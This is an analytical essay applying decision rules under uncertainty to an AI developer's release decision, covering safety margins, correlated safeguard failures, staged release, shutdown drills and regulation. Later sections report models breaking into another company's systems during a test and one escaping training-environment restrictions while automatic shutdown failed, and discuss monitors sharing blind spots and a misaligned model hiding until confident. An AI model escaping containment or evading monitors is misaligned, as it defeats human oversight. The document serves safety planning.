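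Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices follow this rule for some set of distributions exactly when they satisfy certain conditions. Most are standard, such as ranking all options consistently. One weakens a standard condition, so that mixing two options with the same sure outcome must not change which one the person prefers, but mixing them with the same gamble may. Another, uncertainty aversion, means that a person who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. The mixture can be a hedge, because one option may do well where the other does badly.

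The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, but it does not determine which distributions belong in the set. That choice matters in practice because only the most pessimistic distribution for each option affects the result. If the developer includes one adviser's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 2, it will wait, even if a thousand other estimates lie near 1 in 10,000.

### Robust decision making

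Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a method for public decisions where experts disagree about the probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. They would have people and computers search for one together:

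1. Analysts build a program that can generate many different futures from different assumptions.
2. They run each candidate strategy in each future and calculate its regret.
3. They search for futures in which the leading strategy does badly.
4. They revise the strategy, often by making it depend on what people learn later, and repeat the search.

An earlier study by Robalino and Lempert used this method to compare three climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and both together. There were too many possible assumptions to explore in full, so they used a search program to select 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions. They then mapped the conditions that favour each policy. The tax and subsidies together did better than the tax alone when there was at least a moderate probability both of severe climate damage and of markets departing from textbook assumptions.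 Politicians could use that map without agreeing on the exact probabilities.

The table shows the expected value of each of the developer's options, with one row for each estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe | Deploy | Staged release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 39.9 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 39 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −400 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | −4,900 | −60 | 0 |
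| Largest regret in any row | 4,900 | 60 | 95 |

The staged release has the lowest maximum regret, although minimax regret favoured waiting when the developer applied it to outcomes. The results differ because the outcome version considers a guaranteed catastrophe as fully as no catastrophe, while this table only includes probabilities of catastrophe up to 1 in 100. If the range of estimates extended beyond about 1.4 in 100, minimax regret would favour waiting again.

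Choosing the range therefore requires a judgement about what is plausible. Lempert and colleagues write that their approach is most vulnerable when the futures are not diverse enough, and they advise analysts to err on the side of including implausible ones. This helps more with known hazards that people might dismiss than with hazards nobody has conceived of, because a program can vary only the features that someone has built into it.

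### Settling for good enough

Advocates of robust decision making often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that is good enough across the widest range of possibilities. Suppose the developer needs an expected value of at least 20 to cover its costs. The staged release meets this standard in three of the table's four rows, deploying meets it in two, and waiting meets it in none. If the standard were 0, waiting would meet it in all four rows and be chosen instead.

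In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine whether this is a rational way to choose. They point out that its supporters can't yet cite a track record in long-term policy, because the results will take decades to appear. Its appeal rests on the intuition that it is unwise to choose an option because it is best on one's favourite estimate if it would be disastrous on others that the evidence allows.

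One worry is that the rule secretly relies on the probabilities it was supposed to do without. Saying that an option does well across "more" estimates requires some way of counting them. If the developer gives the four rows equal weight, it can average them into one probability, about 1 in 360, and then simply maximise expected value. (It would choose the staged release, worth about 12.)

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one estimate on the list were correct. Perhaps none is, and the whole spread is the right response to poor evidence. But they note that people who use robust decision making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also fails if the developer counts possible futures instead of estimates, since exactly one future will happen. The worry therefore seems justified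 for much of the practice, but this shows only that the method involves a judgement about weights, and that judgement may still be reasonable.

Martin Starr's domain criterion, an older rule, counts how often each option is best, so its choice can depend on which other options are available. In the table, deploying is best in two rows, while the staged release and waiting are best in one each, so the developer would deploy, despite the −4,900. If waiting were not an option, the staged release would also be best in the last row and would tie with deploying. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which similar candidates split the vote. Satisficing instead counts how often each option is good enough. It works like approval voting, where each voter can support every acceptable candidate, so adding or removing one option does not affect the support for the others.

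This advantage requires a fixed standard. If "good enough" means "low regret", as it usually does in robust decision making, the standard changes whenever someone adds an option. Mogensen and Thorstad also think a fixed standard suits catastrophes better. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if it had become unavoidable and nobody had any reason for regret.

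They suggest that approval voting may be better than counting first places, but that another voting method might be better still. They also raise an argument they are not sure they endorse, that options that do well across all the possibilities a person has considered may be more likely to avoid disaster in those she hasn't. This isn't generally true, since a safeguard designed around every known attack can fail completely against a new one. It is more plausible when an option does well for a general reason, such as exposing fewer people.

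### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, proposed another way to choose without probabilities, called info-gap theory. The developer starts from its best estimate, decides on the worst result it can accept, and works out how wrong the estimate could be before each option does worse than that. The option that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

In this table the best estimate is 1 in 10,000, and the error is the number of times higher the true risk could be.

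| Least acceptable expected value | Deploy | Staged release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 40 times | Any error |
| 20 | 1.6 times | 20 times | Never acceptable |
| 45 | 1.1 times | Not acceptable even at the estimate | Never acceptable |

A developer with modest requirements should prefer the staged release or waiting, while one that insists on 45 has to deploy and accept a very small margin. The theory is useful here because it shows how the margin shrinks as the developer's requirements rise.

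The first of Sniedovich's two objections is that info-gap theory is not new, because its central formula is a case of Wald's maximin. For each size of error, the analyst looks for the worst result that an error up to that size could produce. Ben-Haim (2010) replies that a person using maximin must first decide how large the error could be, while a person using info-gap theory need not. Even if she has a figure, the two methods can recommend different options. He accepts, though, that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by attributing a suitable belief to the person who made it. Both seem right about the mathematics, and it matters little to a developer whether the method is called info-gap or maximin.

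The second, more serious objection is that the analysis starts from a best estimate, which may be a wild guess under severe uncertainty, and works outwards until the option fails. Sniedovich argues that values beyond that point do not affect the answer. In his example of dividing money between two assets with uncertain returns, changing the estimates from 16 and 14 to 20 and 20 changes the recommended share of the first asset from three fifths to a half. Ben-Haim replies that the range of errors expands without limit, so the analysis is not confined to values near the estimate, and that its purpose is to find out how wrong the estimate can be.

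In the developer's case, the objection does not affect the ranking, because only one number is uncertain and the danger lies in one direction. Whatever the initial estimate, the staged release breaks even at a risk of 40 in 10,000 and deploying breaks even at 2 in 10,000. The objection does apply when the developer has to decide whether "40 times" is robust enough. If the estimate left out the main pathway to harm, the true risk could easily be more than 40 times the estimate.

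### Infinite expected losses

The example put the loss from a catastrophe at 500,000. If it had been 5 million, deploying would have lost 400 on average even at the modelled risk. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how much can depend on a limit on the size of the loss in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His result, which he called a dismal theorem, is that the expected loss from a possible catastrophe is infinite under certain conditions.

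The result assumes that further losses hurt more as people become poorer, without limit, and that the probability of extreme losses falls slowly. For example, economists sometimes measure welfare as −1/C, where C is consumption, so every halving of consumption doubles the harm, and n halvings multiply it by 2ⁿ. If the chance of n halvings is proportional to 1/4ⁿ, each possibility contributes an amount proportional to 2ⁿ/4ⁿ = 1/2ⁿ to the expected harm, and the total is finite. If the chance is instead proportional to 1/n⁴, which falls more slowly, the contributions are proportional to 2ⁿ/n⁴. This is about 0.1 for 10 halvings, 6.6 for 20 and 1,300 for 30, and the total has no limit.

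Weitzman argued that heavy tails are hard to avoid when data are scarce. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, analysts must estimate its width from a few observations, and averaging over the widths that fit those observations gives a distribution with a much heavier tail. Taken literally, his theorem implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk slightly. Weitzman did not recommend this. He concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on how the analyst limits the worst losses, a choice that can look like a technical detail.

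William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. It requires people to be willing to pay without limit to avoid even the smallest chance of losing all consumption, and nobody behaves that way. He added that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the evidence built up.

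The reply about behaviour is a convincing argument against assuming a literally infinite loss, but it doesn't give the analyst a finite figure to use instead, and a large finite figure can still dominate the calculation. The argument that governments can respond works better for slow disasters than for sudden ones. An infinite loss would also be useless for choosing between options, because if deploying and waiting both had some chance of it, their expected values would be equally bad.

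### The precautionary principle

Governments often respond to uncertain dangers with the precautionary principle. In the version that countries adopted at the 1992 Rio environmental summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require people to stop an activity until someone shows it is safe. Courts have sometimes accepted similar reasoning. Johnson cites a 1980 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed a safety agency to use cautious assumptions about cancer-causing chemicals, at the risk of overprotecting workers.

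The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option. If the principle rules out anything that might cause serious harm, it rules out a medicine that might be harmful, but it also rules out banning the medicine, because a ban leaves patients exposed to the disease. He thought people miss this because they look only at the danger in front of them. The weak versions avoid this problem but are mostly uncontroversial.

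Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, answered this objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He treats the principle as a template with three blanks: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution to take. Once the blanks are filled in, the completed version must meet two requirements. It must not also forbid the precaution it recommends (consistency), and the precaution chosen must be the least costly of those that pass this test (efficiency).

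The principle does not have to forbid everything. Suppose the developer uses this version: "If there is a scientifically plausible way for an activity to cause a loss above 100,000, restrict it so that it can't." This rules out full deployment but allows the staged release and waiting, as long as neither could plausibly cause such a loss. The staged release is the more efficient of the two, because it gives up 60 of the possible gain instead of 100.

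Steel's answer works well for known dangers but is harder to apply to unlisted pathways, because nobody can show that a mechanism is plausible before describing it. As with the objection about dropping a pencil, the developer would need some general reason, such as the system's novelty, to expect worse surprises from releasing the model than from waiting.

### Pascal's mugging

Taking tiny probabilities seriously can also lead to absurd results. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Nick Bostrom developed, a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability you give his promise, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

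A critic could do the same to the developer. She could claim that deployment has a one in a trillion chance of causing a loss of 10¹⁸, which would make the expected loss a million, far more than the gain of 100. The contamination model can be exploited in the same way, because anyone can raise the loss to any level by describing a worse possible outcome.

One response is to cap the loss assigned to any outcome, as the example does at 500,000. Another is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some cutoff. A cutoff is risky for safety cases, because many pathways that each fall below it can still add up to a large risk.

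The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a potential failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wrote the paper after *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Leading scientists disagree about whether to take that danger seriously, but Price thinks those who dismiss it bear a heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. He says they should ask how likely they are to be mistaken, and whether that probability is low enough given the stakes.

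As a rough benchmark, Price suggests that the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species should be no higher than the risk in commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. The comparison is very loose, since a flight and a year of AI deployment are different units. It is also hard to know how far to lower the limit as the possible death toll rises. If a crash kills 200 people and the acceptable risk falls in proportion to the number of deaths, a threat to 8 billion people would require a risk below one in 400 trillion, which no test or argument could establish.

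The principle is easier to defend as a rule about when to investigate. Investigating an unlikely danger usually takes little effort compared with the possible loss, so the bar for doing it should be low. Stopping a project can sacrifice much more, so that decision requires comparing the options. Price replies to the Pascal's mugging objection that people must rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, and that the probabilities experts give for AI disasters are far from tiny. The same reply applies to the example's 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed. That chance is small, but it has better support than a stranger's promise, because people have often found serious flaws in arguments that experts trusted.

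### The cost of waiting

Maximin and minimax regret favoured waiting partly because waiting was perfectly safe in the example. Real delays carry risks, since patients may go without a treatment that the model would have helped to find, or a less careful company may take the developer's place.

Suppose that waiting might let a rival release a worse model, causing a loss of 20,000 that the developer's own release would have prevented. The worst outcomes are now −499,900 for deploying, −9,960 for the staged release and −20,000 for waiting, so maximin favours the staged release. Minimax regret does too, because the largest regret from waiting rises from 100 to 20,100. A developer that uses worst-case reasoning must therefore look as hard for the dangers of waiting as for those of acting. It also has a motive to exaggerate the danger from rivals, since that danger is a reason to release its own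 product.

Waiting can be worthwhile if the developer learns something in the meantime. Suppose the payoffs recur every year and the doubt is 1 in 1,000. Under the contamination model, waiting a year gives up the 29 that a staged release would be worth. If a year of research settled the doubt completely, the developer could deploy if its risk model was right and hold back if it was wrong. That would be worth 0.999 × 50, or about 50 a year, which is 21 more than the staged release, so the developer would recover the 29 in about a year and a half. If the research settled nothing, the developer would face the same choice a year later and be 29 worse off.

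A staged release might teach the developer as much as waiting would, in which case there would be no reason to wait. Lempert and colleagues favour strategies that adapt to new information, but warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive in order to put off a hard choice. A developer can guard against this by writing down, before it waits, which findings would lead it to deploy and which would lead it to stop.

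### Where the rules agree

In the original example, where waiting is free, the rules lead to these choices:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Expected value at the modelled 1 in 10,000 | Deploy |
| Domain criterion, four estimates | Deploy |
| Maxmin expected utility, 1 in 1,000 doubt | Staged release |
| Smallest largest regret, four estimates | Staged release |
| Robust satisficing, standard of 20 | Staged release |
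| Info-gap theory, requirement of 20 | Staged release |
| Precautionary principle, losses above 100,000 | Staged release |
| Maximin | Wait |
| Minimax regret, applied to outcomes | Wait |

The staged release also has the highest expected value for any risk between 1.2 and 40 in 10,000. Someone who believes the total risk, including unlisted pathways, lies in that range can choose the staged release without deciding which rule is right or knowing the exact probability. The developer and its critics then disagree mostly about whether the risk lies in that range.

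Some evidence suggests that robust methods agree on more realistic problems. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) uses a computer model of a town that wants to release pollution into a lake without crossing an unknown threshold beyond which the damage might become permanent. The paper compares three robust methods: giving up some performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, doing well enough across many futures (satisficing), and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. The model was simple, so this does not show that the methods would agree about AI.

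Lempert and Collins also found that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. The second condition matters for the developer because, without the staged release, the only choice would be between a possible loss of 500,000 and no gain at all, and the decision rules would lead to more sharply different choices. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, define robustness as giving up a little expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. The staged release fits this definition well because it gives up 11 in expected value at the modelled risk and makes the worst outcome about 50 times less bad.

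All of this assumes the cap of 10,000 holds, but it could fail. Suppose the limits on access sometimes fail when a catastrophe happens during a staged release, and the loss is then the full 500,000. With a doubt of 1 in 1,000, the staged release is better than waiting only if the limits fail in less than about 5% of catastrophes. The developer therefore needs good evidence that the limits would hold against a failure it has not foreseen.

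## Precautions that work without knowing the failure in advance

The staged release did well in the developer's example because its cap on losses applied to every kind of catastrophe, listed or not. Some other precautions have the same advantage. For example, a coding agent with no internet connection can't attack outside systems for any reason, including reasons nobody has thought of, whereas a filter for questions about biological weapons helps with only one pathway.

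### Safety margins

A safety margin is the gap between the worst conditions engineers expect and the worst their system can withstand. Washington Roebling designed the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge to be six times as strong as necessary. In 1878 his staff discovered that a contractor had been supplying defective wire, much of which was already in the cables. Roebling calculated that the cables would still be about five times as strong as necessary, so he left the bad wire in place and made the contractor add good wire. He hadn't planned for fraud, but it weakened the cables much as rust or a miscalculation would have, so the same margin covered it.

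An AI developer can do something similar with test scores. Suppose it decides that a model scoring 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting needs stronger safeguards. In the past, its models' scores rose by up to 12 points after release, as users found better ways to prompt them. The developer therefore adds the safeguards at 48%. The 12-point margin allows for anything that makes the test understate the model's ability, as long as the error is no larger than past ones.

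OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European rules, includes a margin of this kind. OpenAI treats a model's performance in a single round of testing as a lower bound on its ability. It has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

Safety margins are hard to apply to AI because they need a scale. Roebling could measure the strength of wire in pounds. OpenAI sorts models into tiers and gets a margin of one tier by moving a model up when in doubt, but nobody knows how much this lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A margin on the wrong scale can also mislead. NASA officials, for example, took partly burned seals as proof of a safety factor of three. And the developer's 12 points do not protect against a danger it has no test for.

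### The arithmetic of layers

A developer can also put several safeguards in a row, so that a dangerous act does harm only if it gets past them all. Suppose there are three, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. The chance of such a common-cause failure is

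0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or 5 in 10,000. If the other 95% of failures are independent, they add only 0.0095³, or about 1 in a million. The safeguards are therefore about 500 times as likely to fail together as the first calculation suggested. The table shows what happens as the developer adds more of them.

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with 5% common failures |
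|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 5.0 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 5.0 in 10,000 |

When some failures are common to all the safeguards, the second safeguard makes the system 17 times safer, the third lowers the remaining risk by about 15%, and the fourth barely lowers it. A developer that already has three would do better to look for causes that could make them all fail together than to add a fourth. Cutting the common failures from 5% to 2.5% would halve the risk.

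In the running example, suppose the model attempts something dangerous of an unlisted kind once every five years on average. The chance that an attempt gets past all three safeguards in a given year is then 1/5 × 5/10,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is all the risk the developer's claim allows. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the developer measured the failure rate of 1 in 100 against dangers it knew about, and the safeguards may do much worse against others.

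### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. In N-version programming, several versions run side by side and the majority decides the output. With three versions, the system gives the right answer as long as two of them do.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later became a critic of safety cases, tested this hope in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes their experiment, in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

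Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines the faults behind these results. Many of the joint failures probably occurred because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so programmers who work separately still make mistakes in the same places.

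Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and one question was whether students working on a small problem could represent industrial teams. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing the experiment. The original paper claimed only that independence failed for the program it studied. That modest conclusion is hard to dispute, and it is enough to show that a developer can't take independence for granted.

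Extra versions still helped in the experiment. Its figures imply that two versions picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version. If failures had been independent, two versions would have failed together on fewer than one input in a million. Teaching slides from the University of Washington conclude that extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one, which understates a roughly fiftyfold improvement.

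Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot prove safeguards independent in extremely reliable systems, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. By the rule of three, showing that three safeguards fail together at most once in a million attempts would take 3 million attempts without a joint failure. Detecting a serious common cause of failure takes far fewer. If all three safeguards failed together in 5 of every 10,000 attempts, 6,000 attempts against all of them at once would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem, while testing each safeguard separately would never reveal it.

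Cost used to discourage N-version programming, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are trying it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The old warning about shared faults probably applies more strongly to versions written by one model, because they all come from the same training, whereas the 27 students had at least learned to program separately.

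### What AI safeguards have in common

OpenAI describes its approach as three safeguards that reinforce each other: monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended), and security measures that limit what the models can reach. These safeguards differ from each other more than three copies of a program do, but they can still fail for the same reason.

- *Models.* A monitor built from the same model as the system it watches may have the same blind spots.
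- *Evidence.* Several safeguards may rely on the reasoning that a model writes out, and all of them suffer if that reasoning is misleading.
- *Infrastructure.* An administrator's account that controls both the system and its monitor is a single point of failure.
- *Management.* A team that is late may shorten the tests, the review and the security work in the same week.

The first of these could become more important. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. It sees this as a way for all three safeguards to keep up with more capable systems. That is a good reason, since people can't read everything the models produce, but the change would also make the safeguards depend on the same technology. An AI developer could keep at least one layer that works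 without any model, such as a network cable that somebody can unplug, as the Sizewell B reactor had its hardware backup.

OpenAI has designed its network controls so that one compromised program or service can't by itself open a route to the internet. This design would not help if the same mistake appeared in both controls an intruder had to get past.

### Limiting reach and releasing in stages

Limiting what a system can access reduces the harm from a failure without making the failure less likely. In the reverse stress test, the company's coding agent could write changes to the product and also maintained the tool for restoring old versions. Removing its access to that tool would help whether the agent turned out to be malicious, careless or under an outsider's control, and the company wouldn't need to know which. It would not help against harms that don't depend on that access, such as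 a leak of customers' data.

Releasing to a few customers first limits the damage in a similar way. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, and a new version has an unlisted flaw that gives each customer a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm per month. If everyone gets the version at once, about 100 customers are harmed in the first month. If the company instead releases it to 1,000 customers for a month, then to 10,000 for another month and then to everyone, and withdraws it at the end of any month in which it sees harm, the average number harmed is about 5, assuming that the company notices every case and that cases are independent.

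- In the first month it expects one case, and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one.
- If it sees none, which happens 37% of the time, it expects ten cases in the second month and will almost certainly notice.

The expected number of customers harmed before the company withdraws the version is 1 + 0.37 × 10, or about 5.

Staging works here because the flaw does harm in proportion to use. It would not work for a failure that appears only at full scale, such as many copies of a model reacting to each other's output, because the first two stages might not reveal it. A flaw that takes a year to show would also go undetected unless the stages lasted longer.

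The company must also be able to withdraw the version. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but one that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, can't recall the copies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes open-weight models as difficult to control after release, and lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release among the ten gaps it identifies. A developer can leave the irreversible step until last by offering access through its servers for a year before publishing the weights. The year would reveal some flaws, but it would provide weaker evidence about what people could do after removing the model's safeguards, because they can't remove them while the model stays on the developer's servers.

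### Stopping

A developer can decide in advance what conditions will make it stop, without specifying a hazard. If it waits for trouble before deciding, it will make the decision when it has the most to lose by stopping. Under a rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026, its teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. They don't need to work out what has gone wrong first, which would take longest with an unfamiliar failure.

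OpenAI announced the rule on 18 August together with a pause. Its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. It also had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its policy calls critical. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

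*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Its policy had committed it to a pause at the critical level. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, which shows that it applied a safety margin. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its August risk report were followed (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

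During the pause, OpenAI also widened its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered most dangerous and left other uses of the same models unwatched. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at or above a certain ability level use tools, so it relies less on OpenAI's guesses about where problems will arise. It takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Forlini cautioned that outsiders could hardly judge whether the new measures were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident.

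A stop condition can fail because the shutdown mechanism does not work. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's models got around the restrictions on its training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models again.

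By November, OpenAI's overview of its precautions, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covered every stage from research to public release. The company can now halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞. This is an improvement, but in September nearly all of the delay came before anyone intervened by hand.

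A developer can test a shutdown mechanism without knowing what will trigger it. The developer could raise false alarms at random times and measure how long the shutdown takes. Sixty drills without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the mechanism fails at most 5% of the time. The drills would also get staff used to shutting the system down.

### Revising the case after incidents

An incident can reveal a hazard that no search found. This helps the developer only if somebody works out which claims in the safety case the incident undermines, and changes the case or the system. Safety engineers call a case updated in this way a dynamic safety case. It lists the conditions under which its argument would no longer hold, and the developer watches for them while the system is in use.

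Suppose the developer in the running example claims that its monitor catches 99% of sabotage attempts. Under the dynamic version of its case, that claim would lapse if staff found two missed attempts in any month, or if the developer gave the model a new tool. Either event would reopen the claim and every claim that depends on it, including the 1 in 10,000 figure.

OpenAI already does part of this. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification may fail. Those conditions can't include surprises. The guidelines for training runs that OpenAI published on 28 September go further. According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, they include these requirements:

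- Someone outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically.
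- If a discovery might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect at once.
- After a serious incident, OpenAI investigates the causes and publishes its findings.

The dissent report makes one person responsible for the kind of search that Leveson recommended. The veto is similarly useful because one uneasy reviewer doesn't have to persuade the others. However, the automatic stop alone would not have ended the run in the September incident, because somebody had acknowledged the alert within three minutes.

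The guidelines call for monitoring that reliably catches known kinds of misalignment. They also require OpenAI to keep tamper-proof records of its agents' actions, and this less conspicuous requirement may matter more for unknown kinds. Staff who learn of a new kind of failure can then search for earlier cases, as Anthropic did after the break-ins during its hacking tests. Without the records, the developer would know only about incidents that happened after the discovery.

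Learning from incidents works best when mild ones come first. Suppose a hidden flaw causes a series of incidents, each with a 1% chance of being a catastrophe, and the developer removes the flaw as soon as it notices one. If it notices the first, the chance that the flaw ever causes a catastrophe is 1%. If it notices only the tenth, the chance is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Faster detection prevents most of the harm from a flaw that causes mostly mild incidents. But if half of the incidents were catastrophic, even a developer that noticed the first one would face a 50% chance that it was catastrophic. A misaligned model that waited to act until it was confident of success might pose a similar problem, because it would cause few or no mild incidents. Dynamic safety cases offer little protection against such a model, so the developer has to rely on measures put in place beforehand, such as limits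 on access.

Companies can also learn from each other's mild incidents if they report them. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts, and between 70% and 91% of them, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would effectively reduce the risk. Between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before release would. These figures are opinions, since hardly anyone had yet tried either measure at scale.

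### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories agree to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for gains in a model's abilities after the assessment, tests that understate those abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Signatories should also use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a risk.

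The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Signatories must also follow a structured process to look for others. A template based on the Code (METR, 2025) includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour, which is one way to find risks outside the four.

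According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories analyse each risk they have identified, decide whether it is acceptable, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The margin thus applies only to risks that the search found. OpenAI's framework has a similar limit, since it defines systemic risk as "foreseeable and material" risk of severe harm. Incident reporting doesn't have this limit, because a developer can report an event that fits no category.

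The Georgetown research centre CSET says the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers could add equally careful margins to very different limits and both comply.

Britain has not set a limit either. *Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons committee published on 18 November 2026, puts missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk first among its ten gaps. The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The gap is serious for safety cases because a developer can't show that a system is "acceptably safe" until somebody has decided what is acceptable. The running example's figure of 1 in 10,000 would have no official standard to meet.

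The committee also notes that Britain does not require AI incidents to be reported and has no power to halt a deployment. The AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so there is no guarantee that anyone will act if its assessment differs from a company's. A legal power to halt deployments would also guard against unlisted hazards, if officials could use it before fully explaining the danger.

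The measures the committee thinks may be necessary include targeted laws against known risks and a general duty on AI developers to prevent harm. The duty could cover hazards that no legislator had listed. It would work best for harms that a careful developer could have found, because a court would probably hesitate to blame a company for failing to prevent a harm nobody could have foreseen.
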